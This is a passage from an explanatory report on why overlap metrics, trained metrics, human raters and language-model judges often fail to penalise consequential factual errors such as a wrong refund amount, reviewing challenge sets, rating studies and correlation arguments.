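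Amrhein and Sennrich studied one language pair and two versions of COMET that are now several years old. Finding out whether other metrics had the same weakness required a broader test.

### Challenge sets

A challenge set consists of pairs of texts, one good and one with a known error, and a metric passes a pair if it scores the good text higher. ACES, the largest challenge set for translation accuracy, has 36,476 examples of 68 kinds of error in 146 language pairs. *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2024) used ACES to test 50 metrics from the WMT competitions of 2022 and 2023.

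Many of its pairs are harder than those in the swapped-number test. For dates, the reference might have "November", the good translation "Nov." and the bad one "August". For units, the reference might have "100 feet", the good translation "30.5 metres" and the bad one "100 metres" or "30.5 feet". An overlap score has no basis for ranking the good date higher, and it may rank the bad measurement higher because it repeats part of the reference.

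Moghe and colleagues score a metric by subtracting the number of pairs it gets wrong from the number it gets right, then dividing by the total. A tie counts as wrong. The score is 1 if the metric gets every pair right, 0 if it gets half right and −1 if it gets none right. Their summary groups errors in numbers, dates and units with altered names, nonsense words and other invented content. Some results for this group follow, with the equivalent share of correct choices.

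| Metric | How it works | Result | Equivalent share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word overlap | −0.42 | 29% |
| chrF | Character overlap | −0.14 | 43% |
| BERTScore | Embeddings | −0.06 | 47% |
| COMET-20 | Trained on human scores | 0.02 | 51% |
| BLEURT-20 | Trained on human scores | 0.14 | 57% |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | Trained on human scores and marked errors | 0.57 | 78% |
| MetricX-23-c | Trained on human scores and marked errors | 0.76 | 88% |

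BERTScore and the 2020 version of COMET performed at about chance level. The best metrics of 2023 were much better, so the weakness is not inherent in trained metrics. But 88 per cent accuracy still means that the bad translation scored at least as high as the good one in about one pair in eight. No metric led in every category of ACES, and those that did well on invented content often failed in other categories.

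The refund replies can illustrate the set's three levels of difficulty for numbers and names. The first is the old swapped-number test, in which the metric compares "We will send you 180 dollars by 14 March" with the same sentence containing 810. At the second level, the good text closely resembles the reference, like the version with "shall", and the bad text is the reference itself with a changed number. At the third, the bad text stays the same, but the good text is a free paraphrase. Trained and embedding-based metrics that use a reference lost accuracy much faster from level to level than metrics that compare a translation only with its source. Similarity to the reference still influenced their scores, although their designers meant them to go beyond matching words.

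Another part of ACES tests whether a metric uses the source at all. In one example, the German source mentions a female baker, the English reference says only "the baker", and the two candidate translations say "the female baker" and "the male baker". Only the source shows which is right, but most metrics with access to a reference made little use of the source. An assistant's record plays the same role as the source. A metric that relies on the reference will miss errors in details the reference leaves out, such as a time limit on free cancellation.

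DEMETR, a challenge set that Marzena Karpinska and colleagues published in 2022, has about 31,000 examples with 35 kinds of change, which they graded as minor, major or critical. It includes only translations into English from ten languages, but people checked every example. Here too, the metrics' results varied greatly between kinds of error, and often no metric was clearly best.

Developers can make a smaller version, called a perturbation checklist, for their own product. They list the details that matter, introduce one error at a time into a good reply and check whether the score falls. For refunds, they might change the amount or the date, remove a "not" or add a promise that the policy does not allow. They should also compare each altered reply's score with the scores of correct paraphrases, since comparing it only with the original's would repeat the swapped-number test.

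### Newer metrics

The strongest trained metrics in recent studies are XCOMET, which also marks the errors it detects, and Google's MetricX-24. Researchers tested both in 2026, but none of the three studies below had a category for wrong numbers.

For *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) made 1,031 pairs of translations in which one has a single added error, and 334 in which one has a harmless variation. One kind of error changes a person's rank, for example from "duke" to "king". These swaps resemble the invented specialist titles in the Hamm case because in both, a single fluent word misstates someone's standing.

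The researchers say several metrics fail on such errors, but they standardized the score changes for each metric, so a negative value may only mean a smaller penalty than usual. Comparing two kinds of change within one metric avoids this problem. COMET treated a wrong rank almost the same as a helpful note giving a name's Chinese characters in brackets, with averages of −0.50 and −0.49. MetricX-24 separated them better, at −0.05 and −0.31, and it penalized wrong pronouns strongly, at 1.13. Quinjica and colleagues attribute its lead to the artificial errors its developers included in its training data. Amrhein and Sennrich had only partial success with that method, but it may work better on a larger scale or with a different network.

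A metric that marks individual errors could in principle show a developer the false amount, which an average score would hide. *In the Blind* (2026) compared XCOMET's marks with those of human annotators on translations from the 2025 WMT competition. XCOMET marked 859 of the 1,874 errors that people had marked, or 45.8 per cent. Only 19.8 per cent of XCOMET's 4,433 marks overlapped with a human mark. By the annotators' standard, a team that relied on XCOMET to find errors would miss more than half of them, and most of the marks it checked would be false alarms.

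In both of these studies, the translation contained the error. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, put errors into the reference instead, because references are often faulty. In the 2024 WMT evaluations, no human reference ranked first among the translations that annotators assessed. Across the 2022 to 2024 evaluations, annotators marked at least one error in between 19 and 87 per cent of reference segments, depending on the language pair. Kim and colleagues damaged references in seven ways and recorded whether the score of an unchanged translation rose or fell. They tested eight metrics, five of which use a reference.

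A correct translation should score lower when someone reverses the meaning of its reference, because the two now contradict each other. The metrics' scores almost always fell, but only by a little. For both MetricX-24 and XCOMET, the drop was much smaller than the one caused by spelling errors in the reference. MetricX-24 scores fell by 1.16 points on average when the meaning was reversed, and by 6.19 when the researchers scrambled or deleted letters in about 30 per cent of the reference. XCOMET scores fell by 0.073 for the reversal and 0.214 for the spelling errors.

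Kim and colleagues emphasize that when they replaced names in the reference with others of the same type, chrF gave the translation a higher score in 98 per cent of cases and BERTScore did so in 95 per cent. XCOMET did so in 27 per cent and MetricX-24 in 23 per cent. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because part of the increase probably comes from rewording that brought the references closer to the translations. Changed names should reduce the overlap between two texts, yet chrF rose by 43 points on average, and in the example that the study prints, the whole sentence is reworded.

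A check on natural errors avoids that problem. WMT had two human reference translations for one set of English-to-German texts. Kim and colleagues treated error-free segments of the second reference as translations and scored them against the first. chrF's correlation with human judgements was 0.14 when the first reference was also error-free and −0.16 when it contained errors. MetricX-24's correlation hardly changed, from 0.26 to 0.24.

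Reference answers for an assistant go out of date whenever the record changes. If a refund falls from 180 to 150 dollars and nobody updates the reference answer, the correct reply no longer matches it, and an assistant that repeats the old amount gets the higher score.

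## Ratings and preferences from people and from language models

Unlike overlap scores and most trained metrics, people and model judges can rate a reply without a reference. A rater can accept "We will send you 180 dollars by 14 March" without having seen the standard wording, and can reject a well-written reply because of one false number. But ratings often fail to reflect such errors too. This happens for three separate reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others.

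### Why a rater misses a wrong price

Raters may not have access to the customer's record. The sentence "Your refund of 810 dollars will arrive by 14 March" doesn't look false, because 810 dollars is an ordinary amount for a refund. A rater who compares it with the 180-dollar version can only guess, and may even prefer the larger amount if the instructions ask how happy a customer would be with each reply. Customers surveyed after the chat may remember what they paid, but they can't know whether the money will arrive by 14 March until that day has passed. Training or paying raters better won't help if they have nothing to check against. They need to see the record next to the reply, with invented accounts if customers' data must stay private.

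A rater who has the record may still not look at it, because the 810-dollar sentence reads well, the record is in another window, and there are more replies to rate. Jake Moffatt, too, had the airline's real policy only a click away. To prevent this, a team can make the check part of the task, for example by having raters copy the amount from the record before they give a rating. The team can also plant a few replies with known errors to see which raters skip the check.

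Finally, the rater may notice the error and let other qualities outweigh it. The reply that says 810 dollars instead of 180 is polite and complete, and it gives the right date, so a rater might still give it 4 out of 5. A curt but correct "180 dollars, 14 March" might get a 3. Giving the rater more information won't change this result, because the rater already knows about the error. The rating scheme has to change, either by adding a separate score for accuracy or by giving the lowest mark to any reply with a consequential error.

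The average number of points that a wrong amount costs a reply depends on all three:

Average deduction = a × c × d

The average deduction for a reply with a factual error is a × c × d, where a is the share of these replies for which the rater has the record, c is the share of those in which the rater checks the record and finds the error, and d is the number of points then taken off. Suppose every rater has the record, 30 per cent find the error and those who do take off one point. The average deduction is then 0.3. If one reply in 50 has a wrong amount, the assistant's mean rating falls by only 0.006, and a slightly warmer greeting could raise it by as much. If a rule requires raters to lower a reply from 5 to 1 when they find such an error, d rises to 4 and the average deduction to 1.2. But if the raters have no record, a is 0 and so is the deduction, whatever the rule.

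### How much errors lower an overall rating

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how strongly particular errors affect a single overall rating. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, some from four language models and some from existing reference answers. One group of crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, refusals of reasonable requests and "inconsistency" (misrepresenting information given in the request).

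The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each kind of error lowers the rating and gives unhelpful predictors a weight of zero. Refusal lowered the rating most, and factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had a weight of zero, but each occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of the texts, so the result is weak evidence about their effect.

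The large weight on refusals creates a problem for task-oriented assistants. An assistant that cannot retrieve the amount of a customer's refund should say so and pass the case to an employee. Raters may see this as a refusal and mark it down more than a reply with an invented amount, which appears to answer the question.

Lack of access to a record cannot fully explain the small weight on factual errors and inconsistency. For the summaries and product descriptions, the source text was on the screen, so raters could have found inconsistencies by reading it. The weight may be low partly because raters skipped this check and partly because they judged that these errors mattered less than others. The regression can't separate these two causes. It also relies on the error marks of the second group, who missed many errors themselves. If many texts with errors count as error-free, the estimated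 weight will be too small.

The people marking errors had so little time for each pair of texts that they likely skipped some fact checks. They were instructed to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair and a median of more than 13 pounds an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read a request and two texts, look for every kind of error and do any searching.

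There is some evidence that overall ratings reflect errors better when people look for errors first. The people who marked errors in each text before rating it gave ratings that were, in almost every case, more closely related to the errors than those of the group that had not looked for any. Hosking and colleagues interpret this as priming, meaning that the list of errors drew attention to them. Some of the difference may also arise because a person's general impression of a text can influence both the error marks and the rating.

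Another part of the experiment shows that such impressions influence error marks. The researchers paired some requests with texts written for a different request. The mismatch did not make the texts' factual statements any less true, but crowd workers marked more factual errors in them. Asking raters a separate question about facts therefore doesn't guarantee that they judge facts independently of their other impressions. A good impression may likewise lead them to miss a real error, such as a false refund amount.

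### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to write cautiously, authoritatively, in simple words or in complex ones, and added texts with no such instruction, for a total of 1,500. Separate groups of crowd workers rated the texts' quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex the texts were. The researchers themselves checked 300 texts for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates.

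The table gives the share of texts with a factual error, leaving out those in which the model refused to answer.

| Tone the model was told to use | Marked by crowd workers | Marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers marked errors less often as the authors marked them more often. For authoritative texts, the crowd workers' rate was less than a tenth of the authors', compared with more than half for cautious texts. The pattern for inconsistency was similar. Crowd workers marked it in 2.6 per cent of authoritative texts and the authors in 19.3 per cent, even when the information needed to check it was in the request itself.

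The authors' figures are imprecise because dividing 300 texts among five versions leaves only about 60 for each. The difference between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent comes from a few texts, too few to conclude safely that an authoritative tone makes a model less accurate. The gap between the crowd workers and the authors is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. Cautious texts probably had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

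Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality rating, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Raters may have liked a text because it sounded assertive, or they may have found good texts more assertive. The correlation alone doesn't show which, although the cautious versions did get the lowest quality ratings.

Refund replies usually sound confident, whether or not they are correct. Raters without the record are likely to prefer "Your refund of 810 dollars will arrive by 14 March" to "I think your refund should be about 180 dollars, but I'm not completely sure," even though the second is closer to the truth. Raters need the record to tell whether a reply's confidence is justified. A rule against confident wording would not be a good remedy, because customers need a definite amount and date.

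Hosking and colleagues also give evidence, which they call preliminary, that training on human ratings makes models sound more confident. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta trained with a reward model, was more assertive than the other models tested. But the models also differed in size, training data and other respects. The larger version of Cohere's Command model was less assertive at the same level of quality, so a model can evidently earn good ratings without sounding as confident.

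### Long answers with errors and short correct ones

Raters also tend to reward length. In the first of these experiments, the crowd workers preferred longer texts until the texts became repetitive. A separate experiment tested whether length can outweigh errors that readers could recognize without a special source.

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some answers were correct and others had factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each kind came in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. The researchers edited answers that lacked the intended errors. They compared every kind with every other, in both orders, for each question, which made 5,280 comparisons.

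The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries whom the study calls experts, and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. The experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons. For each group of judges, Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. All kinds of answer start at 1000 and gain points when they beat others. If answers A and B have ratings Rᴬ and Rᴮ, the expected score of A is

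E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rᴮ − Rᴬ)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so two equally rated answers each have an expected score of 0.5.

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
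| Correct with bad grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors at 1025 and short, correct ones at 970. The formula therefore gives the long answers an expected score of 0.58 against the short ones. Experts rated them at 892 and 1029, which lowers the long answers' expected score to 0.31. The experts' ratings are less certain because each kind of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons, but the difference is large.

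The crowd workers' result suggests indifference to errors more than a strong preference for false answers. Even when both answers were long, the correct one had an expected score of only 0.59 against the one with major errors. Yet these errors were not subtle. One answer recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Workers could doubt that advice without access to a company's records, so many of them must have read carelessly or decided that the error mattered little.

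A wrong price would count as a minor error in this study, because Wu and Aji used that category mainly for incorrect numbers and invented names. Raters scored a long answer with one minor error almost as highly as a fully correct one. The correct answer's expected score against the flawed one was 0.52 among crowd workers, 0.54 among experts and 0.60 with GPT-4 as the judge. A wrong number may be unimportant in an answer about stress, but a rater who applies the same standard to a refund will treat a 630-dollar error as minor.

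GPT-4's judgements show more clearly that other qualities can outweigh errors. It rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, at 1206 against 1096. It also rated correct answers with bad grammar below answers with several major errors. Wu and Aji read its explanations and found cases in which GPT-4 had identified the factual errors but still chose the longer answer.

They then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This changed the order of GPT-4's ratings. On accuracy alone, it rated short correct answers at 1158 and long answers with several minor errors at 993. Its accuracy ratings also fell as errors became more numerous or more serious, although this doesn't show that it grades severity as people do.

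Asking about accuracy separately made little difference to the crowd workers. They gave short correct answers and short answers with several major errors almost the same accuracy rating, 963 and 955. A separate question can stop an answer's other qualities from hiding an error that the rater has already detected, but it can't make the rater check facts.

### What people say they value

Raters may care less about facts than developers assume. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) compared what people said they valued with the replies they rated highly. It used PRISM, a public collection of conversations from late 2023. Before chatting, 1,396 participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. They gave "factual and informative" responses an average of 88.7, second only to helpful and relevant ones at 89.6. The participants then rated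 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100.

In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message. The researchers could therefore compare responses to one request from one person, so differences in question difficulty did not distort the results. They also adjusted for differences between the models and for the order in which the responses appeared.

Length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the initial survey had not asked about it. Responses one standard deviation longer than the average for their conversation were rated 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with 1.93 more points, and in refusals or similar disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. Closeness to the topic of the request was associated with 3.69 more points.

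These results don't prove that participants rewarded false answers, because the researchers did not check whether any response was correct. They measured "factual and informative" automatically by counting figures and names per 100 words, so a false response can score as high as a true one. In the refund example, the replies with 180 and 810 dollars would get the same score.

After each conversation in the study, participants gave one rating for how factual and informative their chosen response had been. Longer responses were rated higher, while the density of figures and names made almost no difference. People may use length to judge whether a response is factual, or longer responses may really be more informative, but in either case the rating partly measures length.

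Participants showed no sign of being insincere about their priorities. Those who gave a quality high priority tended to favour models that other participants had perceived as strong in it. They did not consistently favour responses with more of the text features that the researchers used to represent the qualities. People seem to reward replies they perceive as accurate, and without checking, they may perceive a long, fluent, false reply as accurate.

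Chen and colleagues found that more specific requests were informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Asking raters about something observable may likewise work better than asking about a broad quality. Raters of refund replies should check whether the amount in the reply matches the record, instead of rating from 1 to 5 how factual the reply seems. A team can ask separately whether users like longer replies.

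### Model judges and wrong numbers

Using language models as judges might solve the problem of impatient human raters skipping checks, but early tests were discouraging. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called FBI. GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers to 500 prompts, then altered them to add a particular fault, and graduate students checked the changes. The test has 2,400 altered answers, including 516 with changes that should not affect a rating.

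The researchers tested five models that developers often used as judges on faults ranging from spelling mistakes to missing steps. On average, even the best model missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases. The 74 number errors, such as 1887 in place of 1987, are the closest to a wrong price. The results below are for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Task for the judge | What counts as a miss | Number errors missed |
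|---|---|---|
| Score one answer | Score no lower than the original's | 52 of 74 (70%) |
| Explain, then score one answer | Score no lower than the original's | 44 of 74 (59%) |
| Score one answer for invented content only | Score no lower than the original's | 56 of 74 (76%) |
| Choose between the original and the altered answer | Failure to choose the original in both orders | 45 of 74 (61%) |
| Make the same choice on invented content only | Failure to choose the original in both orders | 29 of 74 (39%) |
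| Score one answer with the original as a reference | Full marks for the altered answer | 6 of 74 (8%) |

The other judges did worse than GPT-4 Turbo when they had to explain and score one answer. Claude 3 Opus missed 66 of the 74 number errors, and Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 63.

Supplying the correct answer clearly helped, but the figure of 8 per cent makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the last row counts any mark below 10 as catching the error. GPT-4 Turbo gave 21 of the altered answers a 9 and another 15 an 8. If a team accepted marks of 8 or higher, 42 of the 74 answers with wrong numbers would pass.

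A judge can also do well on this measure by rarely giving full marks. Llama 3 70B gave full marks to only 3 per cent of the answers with number errors, but also to only 13 per cent of those with harmless changes. GPT-4 Turbo gave full marks to 63 per cent of the harmless versions, so it distinguished them from wrong numbers. For the refund replies, a team should check both that a judge accepts "We will send you 180 dollars by 14 March" and that it rejects a reply that gives the amount as 810.

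The explanations suggest why the scores stayed the same. Doddapaneni and colleagues had another model search them for any mention of an error. When GPT-4 Turbo explained and scored single answers, the search found a mention in only three of the 44 explanations for missed number errors. When it judged only invented content, the search found one in 16 of 56. The judge had apparently usually not detected the error, but in some cases it described an error without lowering the score, so a program that read only the score would miss that information.

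More detailed instructions did not always help. When scoring single answers, GPT-4 Turbo missed 57 of the 74 number errors with a written scoring guide, compared with 44 when it only explained its score. The guide used a scale from 1 to 3, which makes it hard to penalize one error in a long answer. A scale from 1 to 5 improved the overall results slightly.

Another category in the same test more closely resembles the situation of a judge that has the record. In 83 answers to mathematical problems, the altered version miscopied a number from the question. GPT-4 Turbo could find this error by comparing the answer with the question, without recalling any outside fact. When it explained and scored single answers, it missed 12 of the 83, or 14 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for number errors in factual answers. The comparison is imperfect because a miscopied number can also make the rest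 of a calculation look wrong, but it suggests that much of the weakness came from missing information.

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) reported similar faults in model judges and reward models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, both failed to detect and penalize false statements that people had inserted into answers to questions about Korean culture. Developers have since replaced all the models in these two studies, so the error rates apply to an earlier generation.

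### Newer judges with and without the facts

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested judges based on a much newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They gave the judges 998 answers to trivia questions, each with its question and a list of accepted reference answers. Human annotators looked up the facts for 400 of the answers and could classify 384 as correct or incorrect.

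Each judge gave scores between 0 and 1. The table gives the average score for incorrect answers and the average points lost by correct answers, both of which should be 0. FactForm is the researchers' own method.

| Judge | Average score for incorrect answers | Average loss for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| Direct score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 |
| Correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 |
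| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

With a reference, the judges seldom gave much credit to wrong answers, and more often made the mistake of rejecting correct ones. The test was easier than FBI in one important respect, because a short trivia answer contains little besides the fact being checked, whereas the wrong number in FBI was one detail in a longer answer. The refund reply is also short, but a judge could more easily miss a wrong amount if the assistant included several paragraphs of advice.

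Many of the rejected answers were correct but missing from the reference list, which was sometimes out of date. Feng and colleagues examined 26 such answers from an earlier stage of the work. Judges given only the references scored them 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges also given facts retrieved from Wikipedia scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Even a very capable judge would make the same kind of error if it relied on an outdated refund record.

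FactForm handles incomplete references by dividing the judgement into steps. If the answer matches a reference and contains no other important error, it gets full credit. Otherwise, the judge compares it with a short note of facts prepared separately, without using the answer. A program computes 90 per cent of the score from the judge's choices, and the other 10 per cent comes from the judge's estimate that the answer is correct.

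This limits how far style can outweigh an error. An answer that matches no reference and contradicts the note gets nothing for the main part, so its score cannot exceed 0.1. If the refund record replaced the note, the 810-dollar reply would score at most 0.1, below a correct reply, however courteous it was.

The extra step is not always worthwhile. When the references were complete, the simpler judge that answered "correct" or "incorrect" was more accurate than FactForm. FactForm also cost about $0.0034 per answer, compared with $0.0008 for a judge with references alone, or $340 instead of $80 for 100,000 replies. A current refund entry gives both the amount and the date, so a simple comparison may be enough. There is more reason to retrieve further evidence when a policy is vague or several documents bear on the question.

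Feng and colleagues did not test judges without any reference, but they cite a 2026 preprint by Kranti Chalamalasetti and Sowmya Vajjala reporting that such judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Using a better model helps little when the answer depends on private records. A newer model may be able to detect a wrong historical date from its training, but it can't check that a particular customer is due 180 dollars unless it has the record or can look it up.

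A judge without the record should therefore decline to score the amount. Some judges in the study could answer that they were unable to decide. In earlier tests on up to 427 answers, 79 to 89 per cent of those given this verdict were correct. A team shouldn't count such cases as errors or leave them out without reporting it. It can retrieve the missing record and run the judge again, or pass the reply to a person who has access to the record.

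### Finding the cause in a particular system

A company can test its own raters before deciding what to change. It can invent 50 refund cases and write two replies for each, one with the correct amount in slightly stiff wording and one with a wrong amount in smooth wording. Three groups of raters then judge the replies. The first group sees only the replies, the second also sees the records, and the third sees both and must say whether each amount matches the records before rating. The test also works for model judges, with separate runs instead of separate groups.

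Suppose raters score the smooth, false replies an average of 0.3 points higher than the stiff, correct ones when they see no record, and 0.2 points higher when they do. If the false replies score 1.5 points lower than the correct ones when raters must compare the amounts, most raters had the record but were not using it, and the company should keep requiring the comparison. If the difference had already changed greatly when raters were shown the records, showing them would have been the main improvement.

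The third group's answers can also show whether raters let other qualities outweigh an error. Suppose the raters correctly mark 48 of the 50 false amounts as mismatches but still give most of those replies a 4. More training in how to read the record would not help, because they already found the errors. The company should report the mismatches separately or set a maximum rating for any reply that contains one. It should apply the same rule before using the ratings as preferences to train a reward model. Otherwise, the model is trained on the 4 with no information about the error.

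## Why agreement with human ratings does not certify a score

Developers usually justify an automatic score by its correlation with human ratings. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that is high when two sets of scores rise and fall together. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of such scores, researchers initially validated most of them this way, though on different tasks, with different statistics and with human ratings of uneven quality. The argument is that human ratings track quality, so a score that correlates with them must track quality too.

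The conclusion doesn't follow, because correlation does not carry over from one link of a chain to the next. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) explains this by treating each set of scores as an arrow and each correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Two small angles can add up to a larger one. If the ratings have a correlation of a with quality, and the score has a correlation of b with the ratings, the score's correlation with quality may be as low as

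ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.9, this minimum is 0.62. If both are 0.7, it is −0.02, so the score might be uncorrelated with quality. That is the worst case, but for a task-oriented assistant even a correlation close to 1 is little evidence that the score catches consequential errors, because these errors are rare and so account for only a small part of the variation in ratings.

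### A score that ignores every error

A simple model shows how small that part is. Let H be the human score for a reply. Let Q be the reply's quality in every respect except consequential errors, and let E be 1 if the reply contains such an error and 0 if it doesn't. Raters take off c points for an error, so

H = Q − cE

Let Q be the raters' score for wording, tone and completeness, and suppose that errors occur with probability p, independently of Q. A metric M that equals Q agrees perfectly with the raters on those qualities, but its score is no lower when a response gives a wrong price.

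M and H have only Q in common, so their covariance is the variance of Q, which is s² if s is its standard deviation. The variance of E is p(1 − p), so the variance of H is s² + c²p(1 − p). The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

correlation = s² / (s × √(s² + c²p(1 − p))) = s / √(s² + c²p(1 − p))

The table uses s = 1 and c = 4, a deduction large enough to take a reply from 5 to 1.

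| Replies with an error | Correlation between M and the human scores |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.93 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 |

The metric is equally useless for finding errors in every row. Its correlation rises only because there are fewer errors for it to miss.

Choosing the metric with the highest correlation can therefore be a mistake. Suppose a second metric deducts the full 4 points for every error but otherwise differs from the raters' scores by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With one error in 100 replies, this metric's correlation is 0.91, lower than the 0.93 of the metric that ignores errors.

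Raters who miss errors make the problem worse. If they find only 30 per cent of the errors, the effective value of p in the human scores falls from 0.01 to 0.003, and the correlation rises from 0.93 to 0.98. If they find none, as can happen when they don't have the record, the correlation is exactly 1.

Real errors may not be independent of quality. If they are more common in clumsy replies, the correlation is even higher, though a low score is then some indirect evidence of an error. If they are more common in the smoothest replies, the correlation is lower.

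*Omnilingual MT* (2026), on machine translation for 1,600 languages, describes the same pattern in real output. Automatic metrics mostly agreed with human judgements, but they often scored a sentence much higher than people did when only its key word was wrong, because almost everything else was correct.

Correlation also doesn't measure how far a score falls. A metric that always equalled a tenth of the human score would correlate perfectly with it, but an error that lowered the human score by 4 points would lower the metric's score by only 0.4. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared several metrics with human judgements of translations from Galen, an ancient Greek medical writer. Human scores for two passages whose translations failed catastrophically were 56.7 points below those for the other passages, but COMET's scores were only 4.8 per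 cent lower.

### Agreement about systems and about single replies

Researchers measure agreement with people at two levels. At the segment level, they compare the scores of individual outputs, such as single replies or translated passages. At the system level, they average each system's scores over the whole test and compare the averages. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the usual formulas. If X and Y are the human and automatic scores of several systems on n inputs, and C is a correlation, then

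segment level = (1/n) × Σᵢ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

system level = C(X̄, Ȳ)

Here Xᵢ contains the human scores of all the systems on input i, and X̄ contains each system's average human score. Researchers can also calculate one segment-level correlation over all outputs, as *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) explains, but then a few extreme scores can strongly affect it.

Metrics usually agree with human ratings more closely on system averages than on single outputs, because random disagreements cancel out in an average. A metric's failure to penalise wrong prices doesn't cancel out, but its effect on the average may be too small to notice. Suppose that, before any deduction for errors, assistant A averages 4.30 and assistant B averages 4.35. A states a wrong price in one reply in 1,000, and B in one reply in 100. If raters find every error and take off 4 points for each, the human averages are 4.296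 and 4.310. The raters still put B first, in agreement with a metric that misses the errors. But in 100,000 replies, A makes 100 errors and B makes 1,000. Even when raters catch every error, their average is a poor measure of the harm errors do.

The same metric can agree well with people when comparing translation systems and poorly when comparing single translations. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, measured how often metrics and people agreed on the better of two systems (giving less weight to uncertain differences) and on the better of two translations of the same text. GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, had the highest score for systems, 0.849, but scored only 0.489 for single translations. YiSi-1, which compares a translation's embeddings with those of a reference, scored 0.791 for systems and had the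 highest score for single translations, 0.558.

Lavie and colleagues also included a metric called sentinel-cand, which reads only the translation, without the source text or a reference, so it cannot check whether a number in the translation is right. The organisers use such metrics to detect tests in which superficial features are enough for a good result. They were satisfied that sentinel-cand ranked low overall. That year's texts were also unusually long and difficult. Even so, sentinel-cand scored 0.494 for single translations, within 0.064 of the best result, slightly more than GPT-4.1 and much more than Claude 4, which scored 0.352.

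Researchers often don't report how well model judges agree with human raters. Yang and colleagues found 433 papers that used both a model judge and human evaluation, but only 254 compared the two. In a subset that annotators read, the median correlation was moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. The judges also failed to agree with people about how useful a text was for its task.

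In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) distinguish choosing the best system from finding out how good it is, and argue that most evaluation only does the first. An operator deciding whether an assistant may quote refunds needs to know how good the assistant is, because the best of three assistants may still make too many errors.

### Correlation studies of dialogue

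Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, tested overlap and embedding scores on open conversation, where the system has no booking or other request to complete. Volunteers rated 100 replies to Twitter conversations and 100 to technical discussions about the operating system Ubuntu. The scores' correlations with these ratings ranged from 0.12 to 0.36 on the Twitter replies, and none differed significantly from zero on the Ubuntu replies. When the researchers randomly split the raters into two groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95, so disagreement among raters can't explain the low correlations.

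The embedding scores still showed statistically significant differences between dialogue systems, which a team could easily have taken for differences in quality. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better on constrained tasks, where a system must put given facts into words and has fewer acceptable ways to do it.

*Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation* (Sharma, El Asri and colleagues, 2017) compared automatic scores with human ratings on two collections of restaurant dialogues. Eleven people rated 100 sentences from each collection. Most of the correlations between scores and ratings were positive. For METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts synonyms, the correlation was 0.30 on one collection and 0.35 on the other.

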